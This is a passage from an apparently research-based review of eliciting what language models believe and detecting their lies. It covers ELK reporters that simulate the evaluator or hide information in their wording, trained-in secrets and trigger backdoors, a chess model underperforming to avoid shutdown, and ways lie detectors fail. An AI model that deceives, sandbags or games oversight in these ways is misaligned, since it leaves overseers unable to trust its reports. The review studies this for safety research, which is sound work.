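Var is the variance, a measure of spread, and the two kinds of question count equally. The result is 50% if the scores for both kinds are equally spread, and close to 100% if nearly all the spread comes from the maths. The result was below 60% for every method that had no labels for the task, including some that separated right from wrong maths solutions well. A high score from one of these methods is therefore weak evidence that the model has a settled belief, or that there is a fact to believe.

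The researchers hoped to do better in two ways. One was to combine up to 256 probes, either by majority vote or by giving more weight to those that did well on the easy labelled statements. Only combinations of PCA probes followed accuracy more closely than political leaning on the political statements. But if most of the probes respond to the professor's opinion, the majority vote will too.

The other approach added easy labelled data to the search for consistency, in the hope that the labels would steer it away from irrelevant features. This sometimes helped, but on the unbalanced set of computer commands, no method that combined labels with consistency did as well as the larger model's probe trained on easy labels alone. Neither approach dealt reliably with all three challenges.

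The study did not cover methods that retrain the model itself, and its mixture of maths and politics was artificial enough that some methods mainly told the two subjects apart. Its most practical warning is that developers who need these methods have no correct answers to check them against, so they may not notice when a probe has learned the wrong feature.

### A reporter that says what people would conclude

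The problem of telling a model's beliefs from someone else's predates CCS. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and people choose the actions whose predicted video looks best. But a thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly, the AI must in some sense represent the theft, although the people watching cannot see it.

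The developers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to read the AI's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can only train it on cases simple enough for people to judge. Two very different reporters would do equally well:

- The *direct translator* puts what the AI represents into human terms. After the theft, it says that the diamond is gone.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would conclude. After the theft, it says that the diamond is still there.

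People judge every training case correctly, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. If people sometimes made mistakes, the human simulator would have a lower loss because it would copy those mistakes.

Checking for consistency would not expose the human simulator. Its answers would be that the diamond is there, nobody has stolen it and the camera is working, which are the answers a sensible person fooled by the picture would give. Its answers to a question and to that question's negation would also produce a low CCS loss.

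Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reviews 197 proposed solutions and describes how the main types could fail. One proposal was to train many reporters and keep those that agree. This helps only if some of the reporters are honest, and human simulators may agree with one another even more than honest ones do.

Another common proposal was a round trip, in which a second model would try to rebuild the AI's activations from the reporter's answers, much as a natural language autoencoder does. The reporter would earn a reward if the second model succeeded. A dishonest reporter could pass by hiding information in its choice of words. Limiting the wording and requiring consistent answers would make this harder, but the reporter could still hide information in details that people cannot check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The Alignment Research Center was looking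 for methods that work even in the worst case, so these are examples of what could go wrong, not evidence that it usually would.

### What the impossibility result proves

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this problem into mathematics. They count an answer as honest if it is the one the AI considers most probable given what it observes:

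P(answer | observations) ≥ P(any other answer | observations)

Here P stands for the AI's own probabilities, which may be mistaken.

Correct feedback can reward honesty even though nobody can see these probabilities. In their example, a football referee earns a reward for every offside decision that an infallible video review confirms. If the referee is 90% sure a player is offside, saying so earns the reward 90% of the time and denying it 10% of the time, so the honest answer has the higher expected reward even when it turns out to be wrong.

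Random errors in the feedback need not change this. If the review gave the wrong verdict 20% of the time at random, the honest answer would still be rewarded 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). But if the errors were predictable, such as a review that always favoured the home team, the referee would get more reward by doing the same. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes an AI can learn to predict, every AI that performs optimally will say what the evaluator believes instead of what the AI itself believes.

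Their main theorem covers the more hopeful case in which the feedback during training is always correct. It assumes that:

- the reward depends on the evaluator's best guess about the right answer;
- the evaluator never makes a mistake in training but would make one in some other situation;
- the training method has no preference among AIs that perform optimally in the training situations;
- the AI and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and each question refers clearly to one of them.

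Under these assumptions, training may produce an AI that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest AI. For example, an AI might learn to judge whether code is correct from labels that are all accurate. If the code later contains a bug too subtle for the human evaluator to notice, the AI could either report the bug or say what the evaluator would say, because both policies fit the training data perfectly.

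The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that training on feedback cannot guarantee honesty, but it does not show that honesty is impossible or even unlikely. Real training methods favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, and they might favour honest ones. Christiano and colleagues had already noted that it was not obvious which reporter training would find, and the theorem leaves that question open.

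A developer could also avoid the theorem by judging an AI on more than its behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest using tools that examine its internal workings. But a tool that looked only for consistency still couldn't distinguish the AI's own beliefs from its representation of what the evaluator believes, because the two can be equally consistent.

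## Does inconsistency reveal a lie?

Reading a model's beliefs from its activations is difficult, so a tester might instead question the model like a detective and look for contradictions. The literature review *Detecting Deception within Small Groups* reports that both laypeople and professionals assume inconsistency is a sign of deceit. Research on people gives this assumption little support, except when investigators can compare a statement with outside evidence.

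### How consistent are human liars?

*What does consistency reveal about credibility?* combines the results of 52 studies with about 4,370 participants. It reports each difference between liars and truth-tellers as g, the gap between their averages in standard deviations. The last column of the table converts g into the chance that a random liar is less consistent than a random truth-teller, where 50% means the cue is useless. The conversion assumes that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width.

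| What the researchers compared | g | Chance that the liar is less consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Details within one statement | 0.22 | 56% |
| One person's repeated statements | 0.05 | 51% |
| Statements by different members of a group | 0.39 (not statistically significant) | 61% |
| A statement and outside evidence | 1.38 | 84% |

When people told their story more than once, liars were about as consistent as truth-tellers. Consistency within single statements differed slightly, but the difference was fragile and came mainly from rare contradictions. Comparing a statement with evidence detected lies much better, especially when interviewers revealed the evidence late or gradually, because liars can't fit a story around evidence they don't know about.

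The psychologists Granhag and Strömwall explained the result for repeated statements with the "repeat versus reconstruct" hypothesis. Liars prepare a story and try to repeat it exactly. Truth-tellers try to remember the event each time, and because recalling an event partly reconstructs it, their accounts change a little. The two groups end up with similar numbers of inconsistencies.

The kind of inconsistency matters too. *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* describes an experiment by Gilbert and Fisher in which people recalled an event twice. Details given only in the second account were 87% accurate, details given only in the first were 93% accurate, and details given in both were 95% accurate. Contradictory details were only 49% accurate, but that figure could hardly be higher than 50% if both versions count, because two contradictory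 versions cannot both be right.

Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues (*Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, 2016) tried to make it harder for liars to give consistent answers. Half of their 48 students stole a wallet in a staged crime, and the other half did four innocent tasks in an office. The thieves could ask an experimenter about those tasks, then had to claim they had done them. Interviewers asked everyone 16 specific questions about the tasks and the office, demanded quick answers, and repeated the questions a week later without warning.

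Truth-tellers gave the same answer both times on 89% of the questions, and liars on 71%. A statistical rule based on consistency flagged 67% of the liars and 29% of the truth-tellers, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. When the rule used only questions about the main events, it flagged 58% of the liars and 12.5% of the truth-tellers, a ratio of about 4.7. Evasive answers such as "I don't remember" gave a ratio of 7. These ratios are rough because each group had only 24 people.

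The liars were also describing events they had never experienced. They answered 33% of the questions correctly, compared with 84% for the truth-tellers, so some of their inconsistency may have come from ignorance. An honest witness with a poor memory might produce the same pattern.

The interviewers' judgements were right only 54% of the time. In *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews*, Masip, Martínez and colleagues (2018) later gave the transcripts to students and police officers. Those who counted inconsistencies, evasive answers or both judged between 60% and over 90% of the suspects correctly. Inconsistency can therefore help expose a human liar, but mainly in interviews designed to produce it.

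### Does lying cost a model effort?

The 2016 interviews relied on the idea that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth. A liar has to invent a plausible story, fit it to what the listener may know, remember it, hold back the truth and watch for signs of disbelief. Time pressure leaves less capacity for all this.

The argument only partly applies to models. Within one conversation, a model's earlier lies remain in its context, so it does not have to memorise them. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 maintained its lies in more than 80% of cases when they asked follow-up questions, without being told to. Keeping up a simple lie seems to have been easy, though they did not measure effort.

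A fresh context doesn't include the model's earlier lie, much as the surprise interview made rehearsal less likely. When Pacchiardi and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to lie about the capital of France, it answered "New York City". In a new session it might name another city, whereas an honest model would say "Paris" each time. But if the model's instructions or training supply a fixed cover story, the model can give the same false answer in every session.

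More elaborate lies may still take extra work. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the most sophisticated deception they know of in language models relied on written reasoning. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that models lied much more often when the prompt let them reason through the lie first. The extra work may therefore show up in a model's reasoning, even if its final answers never contradict one another.

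### What counts as a model's lie?

A model lies when it asserts something it believes is false, so researchers need a way to establish what it believes. Pacchiardi and colleagues count a wrong answer as a lie if the model answers the same question correctly under an ordinary prompt. This test separates lies from mistakes, but it assumes the model's belief stays the same when the prompt changes.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) counts a statement as a lie only if the model knows it is false in the context where it makes the statement. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each statement with what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie.

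Suppose a model told to play a conspiracy theorist says the 1969 Moon landing was staged. This is a lie by von Klinski and colleagues' definition, because the ordinary assistant says the landing was real. It is a lie by Cooney and colleagues' definition only if the model still believes the landing was real while playing the part. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive, though the everyday meaning of "lie" normally does.

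### Detecting lies with unrelated questions

After a model makes a statement that may be a lie, Pacchiardi and colleagues ask it 48 unrelated yes-or-no questions. Some are about lying in general, some are factual, and some have no sensible answer, such as "Knowing that morning breeze is purple, are swift idea quakes green?" They reset the conversation after each question so that no answer influences the next. A simple classifier then estimates from the pattern of answers whether the model lied, without looking for contradictions.

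The classifier was trained only on GPT-3.5 models told to lie or to be honest, then tested in other settings. The table gives AUROC scores, where 0.5 is chance.

| Type of lie | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Prompted lies on topics left out of training | Above 0.99 |
| Lies by four versions of GPT-3 trained to lie | 0.94–1.00 |
| Lies by five versions of LLaMA-7B trained to lie | 0.46–1.00 |
| Lies told to achieve a goal, such as selling an unhealthy breed of dog | 0.76 |
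| Agreement with a user's wrong answer | 0.42 |

When the researchers replaced an honest model's correct answers with wrong ones, the detector still rated the model as unlikely to be lying. The detector's scores also correlated strongly (0.84 to 0.96) with how likely the model was to lie in its next answers. The detector may therefore be picking up that a conversation has put the model in a state where it tends to lie, rather than the particular lie.

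Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested newer versions of such detectors on 13 models they had trained to hide something. The models' written reasoning confirmed that they held the beliefs they denied. One group, for example, had learned to treat the user as a woman or as a man while denying any knowledge of the user's gender.

When researchers prompted the original models to lie, detectors based on activations or answer probabilities typically had a balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. On the models trained to lie, the two earlier detectors, one of them based on Pacchiardi and colleagues' method, fell to 0.50 and 0.52, and a new one reached 0.65. A model that judged the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected for beliefs that were visible in that reasoning.

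The models with a secret about gender also show a useful kind of inconsistency. One of them denied knowing the user's gender when asked, but when it translated "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it wrote *allée*, the form a woman would use. One translation proves little, because any model has to choose a form. If the model used the feminine far more often than its original version did, that would be evidence against its denial, in the same way that outside evidence exposes human liars.

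### Training a model to recognise its own lies

Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme tried a more direct approach by training models to answer "Did you lie?" For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 settings. In most settings, they asked a model a question neutrally, asked it again under pressure, and treated a conflicting answer as a possible lie. GPT-5 then reviewed these answers to remove borderline cases.

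The settings covered very different behaviour. In one, a model acting as a family's publicist denied a conviction that it had acknowledged when asked neutrally. In another, a model playing chess deliberately chose a bad move because, according to its instructions, it would be shut down if it played too well. In a third, a model chose the wrong answer to a science question because a star marked it, then justified the choice without mentioning the star.

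Training Gemma-3 models on half of the lie types raised their AUROC on those types from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other types, their AUROC reached only about 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking an untrained model. Detectors trained on one kind of claimed inability worked on another, but detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors had learned surface features of each setting.

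Simply asking a larger model worked better. Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 without any training. Models generally did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked whether they themselves had. This suggests that much of their success came from reading the transcript, as an outsider could, rather than from privileged access to the reasons for their answers.

In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate how likely each answer was to be true and, separately, how firmly they could defend it. Models often rated deceptive answers low for truth but higher for defensibility. The low truth ratings persisted when the same model saw only the question and answer in a fresh context. As a lie detector, the truth rating scored up to 0.99 when models were asked to state a falsehood and up to 0.89 when they were not.

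Asking a model to rate its earlier answer in a fresh context can work as a consistency check, because a low rating means that the model disagrees with that answer. The check fails when the model endorses the falsehood in both contexts. Other researchers had trained models to answer falsely after a hidden trigger, such as an informal greeting, and some of these models rated their false answers as highly truthful. They may have been hiding the truth, or the training may have changed what they took to be true.

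### Why labelled lies are hard to obtain

All these results depend on lies being labelled correctly. GPT-5 reviewed Hopkins and colleagues' labels and changed about 25% of them. The original labels were especially poor for sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. Many of these changes of answer were probably random. Suppose that adding a user's opinion moves 12% of answers towards that opinion and 9% away from it. Counting every change towards the user's opinion as a lie would give a rate of 12%, although most of those changes may have nothing to do with pleasing the user.

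Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe three deeper problems. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to achieve an outcome by making someone believe something false.

The deception may be a reflex, like that of an opossum that misleads predators by playing dead without planning to. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned only a response to the name. To find out whether it is trying to mislead Alice, a researcher would have to change what Alice seems to know or believe and see whether the model adapts its answers.

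The model may also be playing a part. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the role of a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the president. It denied the breach but surrounded its denial with descriptions of its posture and voice, as if writing a story. A novelist who writes a false sentence isn't lying to the reader, and the model may not have been trying to fool anyone either.

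Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. In other tests, where Gemini played fictional characters, telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked. They infer that the prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, Gemini's answers to "Which model are you?" with and without the prompt contradict each other, but both are sincere.

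Role-play is also a problem for detectors that read activations. Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 answers from three models, half given in character as someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed to flag the false answers, particularly when true and false answers followed the same character's instructions. Each probe also failed at least one test of whether it was tracking something else, such as how likely an answer was or whether it obeyed the instructions.

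### When the output and the activations disagree

A probe sometimes finds the right answer in a model's activations when the model gives the wrong one. Some researchers had compared this to deception. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined such disagreements in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and sorted them by how confident each side was:

- *Confabulation*: the model confidently gives a wrong answer, while the probe is uncertain.
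- *Heterogeneity*: the probe does better on some questions and the model's own answers on others.
- *"Deception"*: the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right.

Only the last pattern resembles a lie, and Liu and colleagues keep the word in quotation marks because the pattern does not establish intent. The pattern was common on only one of three question sets, CREAK, which is a collection of true and false statements. Even there, the model may have misunderstood the task. GPT-J's answers were right 50.4% of the time, no better than guessing, while the probe was right 71.0% of the time. The researchers used one prompt format for each experiment and think a better one could change the results, especially on CREAK.

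On the other two sets of questions, most disagreements arose because either the model or the probe was uncertain. Combining the model's answers with the probe's worked better than using the probe alone in four of six cases, so each had information the other lacked. If the probe had simply revealed a truth the model was hiding, adding the model's answers should not have helped.

Even a clear lie would not show that a model has a lasting disposition to deceive. People who hide a mistake often go on to defend their story and conceal the evidence. But a model might exaggerate how much work it has finished, admit this when challenged, and exaggerate again in the next session. Each exaggeration matters to the user, but the model could repeat them without a continuing plan to deceive.

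### How much suspicion does a failed round trip justify?

A tester can use the likelihood ratio to decide how much a failure should raise suspicion:

odds of dishonesty after = odds before × P(failure | dishonest) / P(failure | honest)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dishonest, meaning it will mislead people when this serves its aims. An honest model fails 30% of round trips for innocent reasons, such as lost information. A dishonest model has the same limitations and rarely gains anything by failing, so it fails only slightly more often, 36% of the time. If it has a motive to mislead on this task, it fails 60% of the time.

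| | Honest model fails | Dishonest model fails | Likelihood ratio | Suspicion after a failure | Suspicion after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No particular motive | 30% | 36% | 1.2 | 11.8% | 9.2% |
| Motive to mislead | 30% | 60% | 2 | 18.2% | 6.0% |

In the first row, a single failure raises the odds that the model is dishonest from 1:9 to 1.2:9, or from a probability of 10% to 11.8%. A single pass also changes the probability very little. If the model has a motive to lie, a failure is stronger evidence of dishonesty, but the model is still much more likely to be honest than not.

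The second row is correct only if the motive leaves the honest model's failure rate unchanged. A prompt that describes a motive may be longer or more confusing, which could make an honest model fail more often too. If its failure rate rose to 45%, the ratio would be 1.33 and suspicion would reach only 12.9%. The tester therefore needs a control prompt that is just as long and complicated but gives the model no reason to mislead.

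A dishonest model could also fail less often than an honest one, which would make a failure slight evidence of honesty. This could happen if the dishonest model aims to gain people's trust and takes extra care when it recognises the test.

### Why repeated failures do not simply add up

Suppose the model fails ten times. Multiplying 1.2 by itself ten times gives about 6.2, which would raise suspicion from 10% to 41%. This is valid only if the failures are independent once the tester knows whether the model is honest. For two failures, the correct calculation is

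ratio for both = [P(first | dishonest) / P(first | honest)] × [P(second | first, dishonest) / P(second | first, honest)]

Suppose the model always describes 68 as "likely" and always reads "likely" as 75. Once it has failed on 68, it will fail on every repetition, whether or not it is honest. Each later failure has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Ten failures are therefore no stronger evidence than one, and suspicion stays at 11.8%. The same applies when a single weakness, such as losing track of long tables, causes a model to damage ten different documents.

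The tester must also count the passes. Suppose a model fails 36 of 100 round trips, the rate expected of a dishonest model with no particular motive, and the failures have unrelated causes. Multiplying the ratios for the failures alone would give about 700 and a suspicion of almost 99%. But each of the 64 passes has a ratio of 0.64/0.70, or about 0.91, and including them lowers the overall ratio to 2.3 and the suspicion to 20%.

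### Is inconsistency itself a failure of honesty?

These calculations treat inconsistency as possible evidence of dishonesty. Some researchers, including Chern and colleagues in *BEHONEST*, consider inconsistency itself a failure of honesty.

The best case for this view starts from the idea that a model invites users to rely on what it asserts. If it tells one user that a medicine is safe and another that it is dangerous, it has misled at least one of them, whatever happened inside the model. Von Klinski and colleagues give a similar reason for defining a lie broadly, since users receive the same false content whether or not the model is playing a part. Hopkins and colleagues also argue that if a model contradicts its neutral answer under pressure and then insists on the new one, something has gone wrong, whatever we call it.

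Another argument is that a model may have no private belief apart from its tendency to answer in certain ways. If that tendency changes with every rewording, the model has no settled view to report, yet it answers as if it had one. Under a consistency standard, the tester also doesn't have to prove intent, which Smith and colleagues' examples show is very difficult.

Inconsistency may be a failure of reliability rather than honesty, because people who are mistaken, confused or persuaded can contradict themselves without lying. A witness who remembers an event differently a week later has not lied, and neither has a model whose belief changes with its prompt, if it reports sincerely each time. And if consistency is part of honesty, a liar with a well-rehearsed story gets credit for honesty that a truthful but forgetful witness loses.

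The two failures also need different remedies. A model that gets confused by double negatives needs better reasoning, while one that knows the answer and hides it needs different motives. Training both to be consistent might fix the first but teach the second to lie consistently.

The reliability view fits the evidence better, because contradictions have many causes that involve no intention to mislead. But inconsistency can lead to dishonesty when a model recognises that its answers vary and still presents one as settled. A tester could look for this by asking the model how likely it is to give the same answer again, then comparing its prediction with how confidently it answers users.

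Even the broader view applies only to assertions, so it would not count a failure to restore a rephrased comment as dishonest.
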